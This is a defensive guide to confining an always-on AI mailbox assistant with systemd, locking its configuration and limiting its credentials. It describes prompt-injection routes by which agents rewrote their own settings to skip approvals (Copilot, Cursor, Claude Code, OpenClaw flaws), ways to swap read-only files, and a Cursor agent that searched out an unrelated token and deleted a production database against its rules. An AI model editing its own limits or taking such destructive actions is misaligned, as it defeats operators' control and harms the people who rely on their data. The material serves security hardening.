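Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained an optional sandbox for shell commands in October 2025. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, bubblewrap, a small program that sets up mount namespaces. At release, sandboxed commands could write to the folder where the session started and its subfolders, and could read most of the machine. Claude Code's built-in file tools ran outside the sandbox under separate permission rules. Both products change often, so an operator should check the installed version before relying on either set of defaults.

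NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw under its own non-root user inside a sandbox called OpenShell. NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026) states that Landlock and container mounts let the agent write only to `/sandbox`, `/tmp` and `/dev/null`, and keep `/usr`, `/lib`, `/proc`, `/dev/urandom`, `/app`, `/etc` and `/var/log` read-only. OpenShell fixes these limits when it creates the sandbox, so the agent can't change them while it runs.

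NVIDIA's answer is clearer about writing than about reading, even though the question concerns SSH keys, which an agent could still read in a read-only folder. The keys are safe only if the container doesn't include the home directory that holds them, or if the Landlock rules also block reading in folders they don't list. NVIDIA's short description doesn't make clear which applies, but an operator can find out by trying to read a harmless test file stored in the same directory as the keys.

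### A service file for the mailbox assistant

Dana's assistant needs two writable folders: `/srv/agent` for the reports and `/var/lib/mailagent` for its own records. Root owns `/srv/agent`, and the group that Dana shares with `mailagent`, here called `mailreports`, has full access to it. The program is in `/opt/mailagent`, and root owns it. She saves the following as `/etc/systemd/system/mailagent.service`:

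```ini
[Unit]
Description=Mailbox assistant
Wants=network-online.target
After=network-online.target

[Service]
ExecStart=/opt/mailagent/bin/mailagent
WorkingDirectory=/srv/agent
Restart=on-failure

User=mailagent
Group=mailreports
UMask=0027
NoNewPrivileges=yes
CapabilityBoundingSet=

StateDirectory=mailagent
StateDirectoryMode=0700

ProtectSystem=strict
ProtectHome=yes
TemporaryFileSystem=/srv:ro
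BindPaths=/srv/agent
ReadWritePaths=/srv/agent
InaccessiblePaths=-/mnt -/media -/run/dbus
PrivateTmp=yes
PrivateDevices=yes
ProtectProc=invisible

[Install]
WantedBy=multi-user.target
```

The `[Unit]` lines give the service a name and make it wait for the network, and the `[Install]` line lets Dana set it to start at boot. `ExecStart=` names the program, `WorkingDirectory=` sets its starting folder, and `Restart=on-failure` starts it again after a crash. None of these lines limits which files the assistant can reach. The remaining lines limit either its file access or its privileges, and Dana can test each of them.

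She first copies the file to `mailagent-test.service`, replaces the `ExecStart=` program with a script containing the commands below, and changes `Restart=on-failure` to `Type=oneshot` so that the script runs once. The script then runs under the same limits as the assistant. She also puts a `canary.txt` file, readable by everyone, in `/home`, `/srv/agent-old`, `/mnt` and `/tmp`, and checks that `mailagent` can read all four copies outside the service. Without that check, a refusal might come from ordinary file permissions rather than the service file.

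| Setting | What it does | Test | Result if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| `User=`, `Group=` | Sets the account and the group for new files | `id` | `mailagent` and `mailreports`, with no `sudo` or `docker` group |
| `UMask=0027` | Closes new files to other users | `touch /srv/agent/t; ls -l /srv/agent/t` | `-rw-r-----` |
| `NoNewPrivileges=yes` | Blocks privilege gains through programs such as sudo | `grep NoNewPrivs /proc/self/status` | `1` |
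| `CapabilityBoundingSet=` | Removes all capabilities | `grep CapBnd /proc/self/status` | Only zeros |
| `StateDirectory=`, `StateDirectoryMode=` | Creates a private, writable folder for records | `touch /var/lib/mailagent/t; ls -ld /var/lib/mailagent` | File created; folder shows `drwx------` |
| `ProtectSystem=strict` | Makes most of the file tree read-only | `touch /etc/t` | "Read-only file system" |
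| `ProtectHome=yes` | Closes `/home`, `/root` and `/run/user` | `cat /home/canary.txt` | "Permission denied" |
| `TemporaryFileSystem=/srv:ro` | Hides everything in `/srv` | `cat /srv/agent-old/canary.txt` | "No such file or directory" |
| `BindPaths=`, `ReadWritePaths=` | Brings back the reports folder and keeps it writable | `touch /srv/agent/t2` | File created |
| `InaccessiblePaths=` | Closes folders for extra disks and the D-Bus socket | `cat /mnt/canary.txt; ls /run/dbus` | "Permission denied" twice |
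| `PrivateTmp=yes` | Gives the service its own temporary folders | `cat /tmp/canary.txt` | "No such file or directory" |
| `PrivateDevices=yes` | Hides physical devices such as disks | `ls /dev/sda`, or the host's own disk name | "No such file or directory" |
| `ProtectProc=invisible` | Hides other users' processes | `cat /proc/1/cmdline` | "No such file or directory" |

In the `/etc` test, a "Permission denied" error would mean that the read-only mount is missing and only the account's permissions stopped the write. `mailagent` has no right to create files there even without the mount.

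For a broader test, the script can run `find / -path /proc -prune -o -type d -writable -print` to list every folder it can write to. The list should contain the reports folder, the records folder and the private temporary folders, and usually a couple of shared-memory and message-queue folders under `/dev`, so any other folder in it needs an explanation.

To run OpenClaw this way, Dana would also have to set the home directory of `mailagent` to `/var/lib/mailagent`, because `ProtectHome=yes` would hide OpenClaw's state folder if the home directory were in `/home`.

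### Gaps in the service file

`ProtectHome=` covers only the three standard locations, so it doesn't protect home directories that an administrator has put under `/data`. Dana would have to list those directories in `InaccessiblePaths=`.

A process can still connect to a socket like Docker's when the mount is read-only, so the program behind it could make changes on the assistant's behalf. The unit blocks access to `/run/dbus` because many system services take requests there. Other sockets under `/run` remain visible, and access to them depends on their own permissions.

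Disks attached while the service is running are another gap. According to the systemd manual, a disk mounted as writable on the host generally appears as writable inside the service too, even below a folder marked read-only. Blocking access to `/mnt` and `/media` should cover the usual places. Dana can test this by adding a pause to the test unit's script, attaching a disk in one of those places during the pause, and having the script then look for a file on that disk.

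Some settings can also fail without an error. If the kernel lacks a feature that a setting needs, or systemd runs in a container that blocks that feature, systemd may turn the setting off and start the service anyway. So Dana has to run the tests on the machine that will run the assistant, and repeat them after moving the assistant or changing the kernel.

The unit also puts one boundary around the whole service, so the dispatcher doesn't run outside the sandbox. However, any command the assistant runs can read `/var/lib/mailagent`, including credentials stored there. Denying the assistant a shell reduces this risk. An agent that needs a shell should run its commands in a second, tighter sandbox without access to the records folder.

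### What the systemd-analyze security score measures

Running `systemd-analyze security mailagent` gives Dana an exposure score for her unit, like the ones for Apache. The command reads the settings without trying to open any files, so the score doesn't show whether she chose the right folders. Adding `ReadWritePaths=/var` would let the assistant write to any file under `/var` that its account permits, but `ProtectSystem=strict` would still earn full credit. Hiding `/srv/agent-old` doesn't improve the score.

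Rocky Linux's guide moves the Apache web server to its own account, then adds restrictions on files, devices and processes, which lower the score from 6.5 to 4.9. Further limits on what the process can request from the system lower it to 3.0. The guide then records the server during a trial run, counts 79 different system calls, and blocks all others, which lowers the score to 1.5.

Blocking all but the recorded calls is riskier for an agent, whose work changes from one request to the next. The agent might later need a call it didn't make during the trial, and blocking that call could crash the program in the middle of a job. systemd's ready-made groups of system calls are less exact but easier to maintain. Rocky Linux also used `MemoryDenyWriteExecute=`, which stops a process from creating new executable code in memory. The guide warns that this may break JavaScript programs, and OpenClaw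 runs on Node.js, which creates code that way.

ArchWiki calls the score "slightly misleading" because no real application can use every restriction. It also describes several kernel-protection settings as unnecessary for a service that runs under an ordinary account, whereas the systemd manual recommends turning on as many restrictions as possible without breaking the program. The extra settings do little harm if the assistant still works. But a good score that comes from such settings isn't worth having if the assistant can still read the salary file.

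### Limiting reads as well as writes

`ProtectSystem=strict` stops the assistant from changing most files but doesn't stop it from reading any of them. If the unit had only that line and `ReadWritePaths=/srv/agent`, the assistant couldn't write to `/srv/agent-old` but could still read every file there that its account has permission to read. It could then email the contents. Reading a file would also send its contents to the model provider, because the result goes back to the model.

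Coding agents with broad read access can partly offset the risk of leaks by cutting off the network, as Codex did by default. The mailbox assistant can't do this because it needs the network to fetch mail and reach a remote model. For an assistant like this, read limits matter at least as much as write limits.

Dana's unit blocks access to the home directories and hides the rest of `/srv`, but the assistant can still read public files in `/etc`, `/opt` and parts of `/var`, including any that contain a password someone left readable. She can have the test script list every readable file outside `/usr`, then correct the permissions or hide more folders.

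A stricter design starts with an empty file tree and adds only what the program needs. ArchWiki does this by setting `TemporaryFileSystem=/:ro` and binding in the required paths, typically the program, its libraries, security certificates, time zone data and the settings file for looking up internet addresses. The method is unsupported and could break with a new version of systemd. It also conflicts with `ProtectSystem=` and `ProtectHome=`, which would make the whole tree visible again, so adding it to Dana's unit as written would not create the intended limit.

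`RootDirectory=` is the supported alternative. It gives the service a separate folder as its top directory, and the operator has to put the program and all its supporting files there. ArchWiki suggests starting with broad paths, such as all of `/usr`, and narrowing them once the program runs. While narrowing them, the operator should test the agent's unusual jobs as well as its daily ones, because a missing library may only show up when the agent first opens an attachment that needs it.

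## Why should the agent be unable to edit its own configuration?

An agent that can edit its own configuration can remove the limits the operator set there, and the change persists after a restart. The mailbox assistant can't edit Dana's systemd unit, because root owns it. But some of her limits on the assistant, such as the ban on shell access and the path check in its file tools, are stored in the agent service's own settings. If the assistant can write to those settings, an attacker can send an email that leads the model to remove those limits.

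### How a settings file grants permission

When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then saves the approval as an allow rule in a settings file inside the project, which lets the command run without a prompt next time. If the agent added a rule to that file, the rule would have the same effect. Claude Code also applies most settings edits, including changes to permissions, while the session is running, so the agent's rule may take effect without a restart.

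The OpenClaw project tells operators to treat anyone who can modify its state folder or configuration as a trusted operator. According to OSV, the project also considers the model "not a trusted principal". An unsandboxed agent's commands can modify both the folder and the configuration, so these positions are consistent only if something stops the model from writing to those files.

If the mailbox assistant edited its configuration to give itself a shell, the limits in Dana's unit would still hold. But other edits could let a stranger give the assistant orders, or could redirect its requests, and the credentials in them, to a different server. The account and the mounts wouldn't prevent either.

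### Which files count as configuration

An agent service usually reads its instructions and limits from several places, so an operator who protects only the main settings file leaves the agent able to edit the others.

| File | What an edit can change |
|---|---|
| Permission settings | Which tools the agent may use and which commands need approval |
| Lists of approved senders | Who may give the agent orders |
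| Lists of tools, plugins and MCP servers | Which code runs inside the service or beside it |
| Hooks and start-up scripts | Which commands run automatically, for example when a session starts |
| Service definition | The account, the visible folders and the restart rule |
| Scheduled jobs | What the agent does later without a new request |
| Skills | Instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task |
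| Standing instructions and memory | Text that the model receives in later sessions |
| Environment files | Server addresses, keys and other values that the program loads |

OpenClaw's plugins run in the same process as the gateway, so a new plugin has all of the gateway's access. The gateway can also pick up an edited skill on the agent's next turn, without a restart. OpenClaw advises operators to treat plugins and skills as trusted code. Its scheduled jobs keep running after the conversation that created them ends, and they can restart an agent that someone has stopped.

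Environment files, usually named `.env`, are easy to miss because they often sit in the workspace beside ordinary project files. OpenClaw reads them but ignores any variable whose name starts with `OPENCLAW_`, the prefix for its own controls. It also ignores the server addresses for several chat services, so a downloaded project can't redirect the agent's messages. The same variables work when set in the service definition, which the operator controls.

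The agent should also be unable to edit its own program's code, because it could bypass its permissions by changing the code that checks them. In Dana's setup, root owns the code in `/opt/mailagent`.

### How OpenClaw's list of forbidden settings fell behind

OpenClaw gives its agents a `gateway` tool that can read and change the gateway's configuration. Only the owner's sessions may use it. That restriction doesn't prevent prompt injection, so OpenClaw added a guard that compared each change the model requested with a list of forbidden settings that developers maintained by hand.

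According to an advisory OSV published on 25 April 2026, the guard's list omitted the sandbox policy, the switches that enable plugins, the gateway's login and encryption settings, the list of MCP servers, and the settings that harden file access. A manipulated model with access to the tool could change any of these permanently. Version 2026.4.20 extended the guard's list and closed two less obvious gaps that had let through changes to a single agent or to one entry within a list.

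The longer list was still incomplete, and a second advisory, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, followed on 5 May. According to OSV, the configuration schema, the full set of settings that OpenClaw recognises, had outgrown the list. Some of the unprotected settings affected how commands run, where network traffic goes, and which credentials the gateway forwards. The first advisory was rated medium severity and the second high. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.23* places the flaw in the standard category "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs".

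Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. The model may now change some prompt and model settings, and the settings that control whether the agent needs a mention to answer in a group. The tool rejects every other change before it reaches the gateway.

A list of forbidden settings is safe only if it includes every setting that is risky for a model to change, while a list of permitted settings is safe if it includes none of them. If a developer adds a risky setting to the program and forgets to update the lists, the model can change that setting under the forbidden list but not under the permitted list.

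People also notice when a harmless setting is missing from the permitted list, because the agent's request fails and somebody complains. A risky setting missing from the forbidden list goes unnoticed until a researcher or an attacker finds the gap.

A list of permitted settings can still allow risky changes. An entry that covers a whole group of settings will also cover any risky setting that a developer later adds to the group. Permitted settings can also have side effects. OpenClaw warns that older and smaller models are less resistant to prompt injection, so switching to one could make the next attack easier. For the mailbox assistant, Dana should deny the `gateway` tool altogether, along with `cron`, which creates scheduled jobs, as OpenClaw advises for agents that handle untrusted text.

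The guard also protects only one route to the configuration. Another OSV advisory describes a chat command that saved lists of approved senders without checking the caller's rights again. A client with ordinary write access could use the command to make changes that the direct route reserved for administrators. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.24. An agent with an unrestricted shell can still bypass both routes and edit the configuration file itself.

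### Settings flaws in Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code

Three coding agents had flaws that let a manipulated model write a settings file and so gain permission to run commands. Each had some protection, but it acted too late or missed a file.

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside editors such as Microsoft's VS Code. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the agent's edits were saved to disk before users could choose to keep or undo each one. VS Code reloads some settings files as soon as they change, so a new setting could take effect before the user reviewed it. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, one setting in the project folder turned off all confirmation requests, including those for shell commands.

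Embrace The Red reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August updates. The official record, CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53773, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and a fix in Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12. The record describes the flaw only as "command injection", so the link to the settings file comes from the researcher's account.

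VS Code's developers stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace. This didn't protect the settings inside the workspace, so they also began to require confirmation before the agent could edit sensitive files. Microsoft later recorded a path-handling flaw in the Copilot Chat extension, CVE-2025-62449, that could bypass this protection.

Cursor, another code editor with a built-in agent, asked for approval before the agent edited a dotfile (a file whose name starts with a dot and which often holds settings), but not before it created one. According to the CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the agent could therefore create the file that lists MCP servers if the project didn't have one. That file can name commands for the editor to run. Version 1.3.9 fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-54135, which has a severity score of 8.6.

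Claude Code's sandbox had nearly the same flaw. On Linux, it made one of the project's two settings files read-only, but NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* reports that it didn't protect the other, `settings.json`, if that file didn't exist when Claude Code started. Because the folder was writable, code inside the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. The next time the user started Claude Code, the hook ran outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.7.

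Researchers demonstrated the Copilot flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of either the Copilot or the Cursor flaw when it assessed them in August 2025. Flaws of this kind are more dangerous in always-on agents. A developer may notice a changed settings file or a calculator opening unexpectedly, but nobody is watching the mailbox assistant at night. If it crashes, systemd restarts it, which would also run any start-up hook.

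Before version 2.1.257, any Claude Code settings file could start the agent in a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, files in the project folder can no longer do this. In other modes, Claude Code generally asks before writing to its own settings folder, but Anthropic warns that the prompt-skipping mode allows even those writes without asking. An administrator can disable that mode through the organisation's managed settings, which override a user's own files.

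Claude Code combines the permission lists in managed settings with those in other settings files, so a project file can add an allow rule to the administrator's list. It can't remove a deny rule, and deny rules apply in every mode. An administrator who wants to block something therefore has to deny it explicitly, not just leave it off the managed allow list.

### Why a read-only file can still be replaced

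On Linux, a file's permissions control who can change its contents, but the folder's permissions control who can delete it, rename it or create another. Suppose Dana puts `settings.json` in `/srv/agent`. Root owns the file, and only root can write to it. But `mailagent` can write to the folder through its group, `mailreports`.

| What `mailagent` tries to do | Permission that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
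| Change the text in `settings.json` | Write permission on the file | Refused |
| Rename or delete `settings.json` | Write and search permission on the folder | Allowed |
| Create a new `settings.json` | Write and search permission on the folder | Allowed |

The assistant can't edit Dana's file, but it can move the file elsewhere and put its own in the same place, even if Dana's is marked read-only. A program that looks for `/srv/agent/settings.json` will then load the assistant's version.

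The sticky bit, a folder setting that Linux uses on `/tmp`, lets only root, a file's owner and the folder's owner delete or rename the file. It would protect Dana's existing file, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from creating a settings file that doesn't exist yet, which was the gap in Cursor and Claude Code.

The agent's account also has to be unable to write to any folder on the path to a protected file. If `mailagent` could write to `/srv`, it could rename the `agent` folder and create another with the same name.

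The owner-only permissions that OpenClaw recommends for its state folder don't help here either, because the agent's account is the owner.

### Moving the configuration out of reach

The simplest repair is to keep the configuration in a root-owned folder outside the workspace. Dana can create one and copy her settings into it:

```sh
install -d -o root -g mailreports -m 0750 /etc/mailagent
install -o root -g mailreports -m 0640 config.json /etc/mailagent/config.json
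```

The assistant can read the file through its group but can't change it or create other files in the same directory. If the program accepts a configuration path as an option, Dana adds the new path to `ExecStart=`. As a second protection, `ProtectSystem=strict` in her unit already makes `/etc` read-only for the service.

The earlier `touch /etc/t` test checks the read-only mount. To check the folder permissions separately, she can run `touch /etc/mailagent/t` as `mailagent` outside the service, which should fail with "Permission denied".

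Some programs only read their settings from a folder that they also write to. Dana can keep the real file in `/etc/mailagent` and use `BindReadOnlyPaths=` to make it appear, read-only, where the program expects it. The kernel prevents the service from deleting or renaming the file while it is a mount point, but not from renaming an ordinary folder above it. OpenClaw's configuration is in `.openclaw`, inside the account's home directory, so the agent could rename `.openclaw` and create a new one. Dana can prevent this by also binding `.openclaw` to its own path with `BindPaths=`, which makes the folder a mount point too. OpenClaw's commands for saving settings would then fail inside the service, so she would have to change settings from outside it.

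Any file that the program would load if it existed needs the same protection, even if Dana has no settings to put in it. She can create an empty but valid version in advance and protect that. In systemd, a dash before a path in a setting such as `ReadOnlyPaths=` means the path is skipped if nothing is there, which leaves a missing settings file unprotected, much as in Claude Code. Without the dash, the service won't start until the file exists.

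Another approach is to give the component that enforces the rules its own account. Rampart, a tool that checks an agent's commands against a written policy, runs by default under the same user as the agent. Its documentation says this lets the agent weaken the policy and read the audit log. If Rampart runs under a separate user, the agent sends it requests over a local network connection and needs no access to the policy file. The documentation also says this separation fails if the agent runs as root or has unrestricted sudo.

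Rampart also loads policy files from project folders, where an agent might be able to edit them, but these files can only add restrictions. Other programs could apply the same rule to any settings file that has to stay in the workspace.

### Detecting changes with hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, any edit produces a different one. Dana can record the hashes of her configuration, program and service files, then compare them regularly:

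```sh
find /etc/mailagent /opt/mailagent /etc/systemd/system/mailagent.service* \
  -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2 > /root/mailagent.new
diff /root/mailagent.approved /root/mailagent.new
```

On the first run, she inspects the files and saves the list as `mailagent.approved`. Later runs print nothing if the files haven't changed. Comparing complete lists also reveals new files, which checking only the recorded hashes would miss. Both lists are in root's home directory because an agent that could edit the approved list could hide its changes.

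This check finds a change but doesn't prevent it. If Dana runs it every hour, the assistant could work under a changed setting for most of an hour, and the check would miss a file that someone changes and restores between two runs. Claude Code can react sooner through a hook that runs whenever it detects an edited settings file, but the agent could also change the hook if it can edit the file that defines it.

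The assistant shouldn't be able to alter any of the files in Dana's list, so a difference means that an administrator or a software update changed a file, or that one of the other protections has failed. After an incident, OpenClaw recommends reviewing recent configuration changes that could have widened access, and dated lists would show when each file changed.

### Letting the agent propose changes

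Locking the configuration makes an agent less convenient. Part of OpenClaw's appeal is that a user can change how it behaves by asking it in a chat, and a user who has to log in to the server and edit a file may not bother to change it. A locked file also prevents the program from saving approvals like Claude Code's "don't ask again", so the user has to keep answering the same question.

The agent can still work out what to change, as long as the operator applies it. For the mailbox assistant, the process could work like this:

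1. The assistant writes a complete proposed configuration to `/srv/agent/proposals`.
2. A script that runs as root copies the proposal, without following links, to a folder that the assistant can't write to.
3. The script checks that the copy is valid and shows Dana every difference from the configuration in force.
4. If Dana approves, the script installs that same copy, updates the approved hashes and restarts the service.

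Making the copy before the review stops the assistant from replacing the proposal after Dana has read it. She should also judge the differences rather than the assistant's explanation of them, because a hostile email could have shaped both. Unlike Copilot's edits, the proposed changes don't take effect until she answers.

Requiring approval can delay changes, since a request made at midnight waits until morning, and people who see many requests start to accept them without reading them. But configuration changes are much rarer than commands, so an operator can require approval for each one without the constant interruptions that lead people to turn off command prompts.

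The assistant can still be allowed to change a few settings. Dana might let it choose the language of its reports and the hour it writes them. These two settings would go in a separate file that the assistant can write to, and the program would accept no other settings from that file and only a fixed range of values for each. This is a smaller version of OpenClaw's permitted list. The choice of model and the list of approved senders would stay in the root-owned file.

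The case for letting an agent change its own configuration is stronger for a general personal assistant, which may need a new tool for each new task. But if its owner lets it install tools without review, the permission settings limit very little, because the agent can install another tool to do whatever its current ones can't.

### Memory and standing instructions

Memory is harder to protect than configuration because the agent has to write it. A program can reject a setting that isn't on a list, but a note in plain language has no fixed set of safe values. A note saying "The customer prefers a reply by email" is useful, but one saying "The customer wants copies of all invoices sent to this address" looks similar and could cause a leak every week.

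Operators can at least separate their own instructions from the agent's notes. Dana's description of the job, including what the assistant must never send, belongs in `/etc/mailagent` with the other settings, and so do skills. The assistant's notes go in `/var/lib/mailagent`, and the prompt builder can label them as notes in the model's input. The label doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions it finds in the notes.

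If the configuration is locked, a false memory can't give the assistant a new tool or sender. It can still lead the assistant to misuse the access it already has, so the less free text the assistant carries from one day to the next, the better. The mailbox assistant mainly needs to remember which emails it has dealt with. Ordinary code can store their message numbers and dates without involving the model, and an attacker can't hide an instruction in a field that accepts only a number.

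For agents that need to remember more, the operator can have the software record which message led to each note and delete notes after a set time. A daily copy of the notes file, kept in a folder the agent can't write to, lets the operator see what changed and restore an earlier version. Hashes are of little use here because the file is supposed to change. Reading the new lines takes longer than comparing hashes, but it is feasible on a service that adds only a few notes a day.

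OpenClaw suggests having a separate agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, summarise untrusted text for the main agent. The separate agent can't use tools it lacks to carry out a hostile instruction, but it could repeat the instruction in its summary, and the main agent could then save it as a memory.

OpenClaw's read-only workspace mode disables the tools for writing and editing files in the workspace. This protects any instructions and memory files there, but the agent can no longer add to them. The mode suits an agent that starts each job from scratch. An assistant that learns its owner's preferences needs at least one writable file, and the operator should assume that text from strangers may end up in it.

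## How should the agent hold its credentials?

An agent service should hold as few credentials as possible, and each should allow only what the job needs. The operator should, where possible, give the credential to a separate program, called a proxy, which adds it to the agent's requests so the agent never receives it. Limits on accounts, folders and configuration can't replace these measures, because an agent that misuses a credential does the damage on another company's servers.

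### What file limits leave open

Suppose the mailbox assistant's credential lets it delete messages as well as read them, and a hostile email leads the model to empty the mailbox. The assistant sends a request over the network to the mail provider. Dana's host allows it because the host checks only whether the service may use the network. The provider finds the credential valid and deletes the messages, even though every setting in Dana's unit has worked as intended.

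Most services accept a key or token from anyone who presents it, on any computer. Someone who copies the agent's key can therefore use it from elsewhere, even after the agent is shut down.

File limits still matter, because they can keep the agent away from keys that other programs have left on the host.

### How a token for domain names deleted a database

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies and kept its database with Railway, which rents out servers and storage. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage.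 It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single request that deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and its backups.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, but the written rules in its input are easier to judge. They prohibited running destructive commands unless the user asked, but they could not block one.

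Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names, and he writes that he didn't know it could delete anything. Abdelwahab agrees in Railway's article, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token had too much access. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and customers can limit a project token to one environment. Outside apps can also ask a user for specific permissions through OAuth, a standard for delegated access. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious.

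The two accounts differ on whether a safer token existed. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. But Abdelwahab lists a token that can be limited to one environment, and a token for staging alone should have protected the production volume. Apart from OAuth, the list has no token limited to a single kind of operation, such as managing domain names. If PocketOS had needed to manage domains in production, even the narrowest token might have allowed the deletion.

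The next morning, renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

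Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case of a disaster, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The deletion request had also marked the ordinary backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable. He doesn't say which copy the recovery used. PocketOS could neither see nor restore the backup by itself, so it was little help that weekend.

Before the incident, Railway waited 48 hours to carry out a deletion requested in its dashboard, but carried out API deletions immediately. It now waits 48 hours in both cases and also delays deleting backups. This makes many accidents reversible, but only if somebody notices in time. If an unattended agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours end on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone is back at work. An operator should therefore set up an alert for deletions and keep a backup that no credential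 on the agent's host can delete.

The API was also dangerous for people. In a post on Railway's forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer describes deleting the wrong production volume with the same API call on 13 April, eleven days earlier.

### How an agent gave away METR's key

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, lost a key in a different way. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server had a web dashboard for controlling the agents. The researcher had deliberately made the dashboard reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The server also held an API key for METR's account with a model developer. The key gave access only to publicly available models, and the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data.

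An AI tool had written much of the dashboard's code, which had a fail-open flaw, meaning the dashboard let people in when the login check failed. The flaw silently disabled the login and left the dashboard open to everyone for several days. METR suspects the attacker found the dashboard by searching public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

The attacker then asked an agent for its API key, and the agent revealed it. Anyone who reached the dashboard could give the agents orders, so the attacker didn't need a hidden instruction. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server so they could return, and used the stolen API key for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000, but METR didn't lose that money because the developer had given it the credits for free.

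Three things kept METR from noticing the theft. Its evaluations use models heavily and often produce odd errors about usage limits, so staff were used to them. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding those limits. And since the credits were free, no bill or budget would have revealed it. At the time, METR couldn't put a spending limit on a key of this kind.

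Once staff realised that the extra usage didn't come from an evaluation, they traced it to the server. METR revoked the researcher's access, copied the server's disk for investigation, replaced every credential on the server, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the model developer. An outside security firm, Calif, checked the findings, and METR concluded that the attacker had taken only the one key.

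METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on machines it doesn't manage, and it now reviews any application researchers want to make public. It also made its credentials expire sooner, reduced their permissions and added spending alerts to keys where possible. Because alerts only work if someone reads them, METR also worked to remove the false alarms that had led staff to ignore them.

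### What to decide before issuing a credential

Each agent should have its own identity at every service it uses. If the mailbox assistant shares Dana's mail login, nobody can tell from the provider's records which of them deleted a message, and revoking the login locks Dana out as well. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues that an agent needs its own account, minimal permissions and a separate record of its actions. Theft of a key is also easier to spot when only one small assistant uses it, because unusual traffic stands out more than it would on a key shared by a whole organisation.

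The credential should have the narrowest permissions the provider offers. The mailbox assistant only needs to read one mailbox, so its token shouldn't allow it to send mail, delete mail or change forwarding rules. Dana should test this by trying to send a harmless message with the token, as she tested her service file, because a token's name or intended purpose may not match what it permits. If the provider can't limit a token to reading, she can forward copies of the team's mail to a second mailbox and give the assistant access only to that one.

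A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a copied credential. If METR's key had expired after seven days, the attacker would have had to steal another to continue for three weeks. But an access token that lasts an hour gives little protection if the thief can also copy the refresh token that renews it.

Paid services also need a spending cap. If METR had been able to set a cap of $500 a day, three weeks of theft would have used at most $10,500. A cap can also stop legitimate work, so Dana might set it at several times the assistant's usual daily cost, with an alert at half that amount. If the provider offers no cap, a proxy can limit the number of requests.

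Finally, the operator should write down every credential, what it allows and who can revoke it. Dana's list could look like this:

| Credential | What it allows | Who holds it | Life | Who can revoke it | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox access token | Reading the team mailbox | Mail fetcher | 1 hour | Dana or the mail administrator | Fetching mail |
| Mailbox refresh token | Obtaining new access tokens | Mail fetcher | 30 days | Dana or the mail administrator | Fetching mail, within an hour |
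| Model provider key | Model requests up to $20 a day | Proxy | 30 days | Dana or the office manager | All of the assistant's work |

The list shouldn't contain the secrets themselves. Dana should keep it off the agent's host, because she'll need it most when she has shut that host down or no longer trusts it. Two people can revoke each credential, so one of them is likely to be reachable at night. Services differ in how quickly they stop accepting a revoked credential, so she can add each service's delay to the list once she has measured it.

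Making the list may also turn up credentials that nobody remembers. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* names common places to look, including `.env` files, the settings folders of cloud and container tools, saved Git passwords, and files ending in `.pem` or `.key`. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose such files to an agent. Such a search might have found the PocketOS token before the agent did.

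### How much each storage method exposes

Storage methods differ in what a misled agent could reveal. The table assumes that the agent can run commands under its service's account.

| Method | What a misled agent could disclose | What the method protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Every key in the service's environment | Publishing the key along with the program's files |
| Readable file | Every key in any file the account can read | Other accounts, if the file's permissions are right |
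| systemd credentials | The keys assigned to this service | Other services and, with encryption, a stolen disk |
| Secret manager | Every key the service may fetch | Scattered and outdated copies |
| Proxy outside the agent's process | None of the keys the proxy holds | Theft of the key through the agent |

Environment variables are a convenient place to keep credentials, but by default every command the agent runs inherits them. ZenML, a software company, gives the example of an agent that reads a token from its environment and includes it in a web address. The token then appears in the receiving site's access log, and no error or alert signals the leak.

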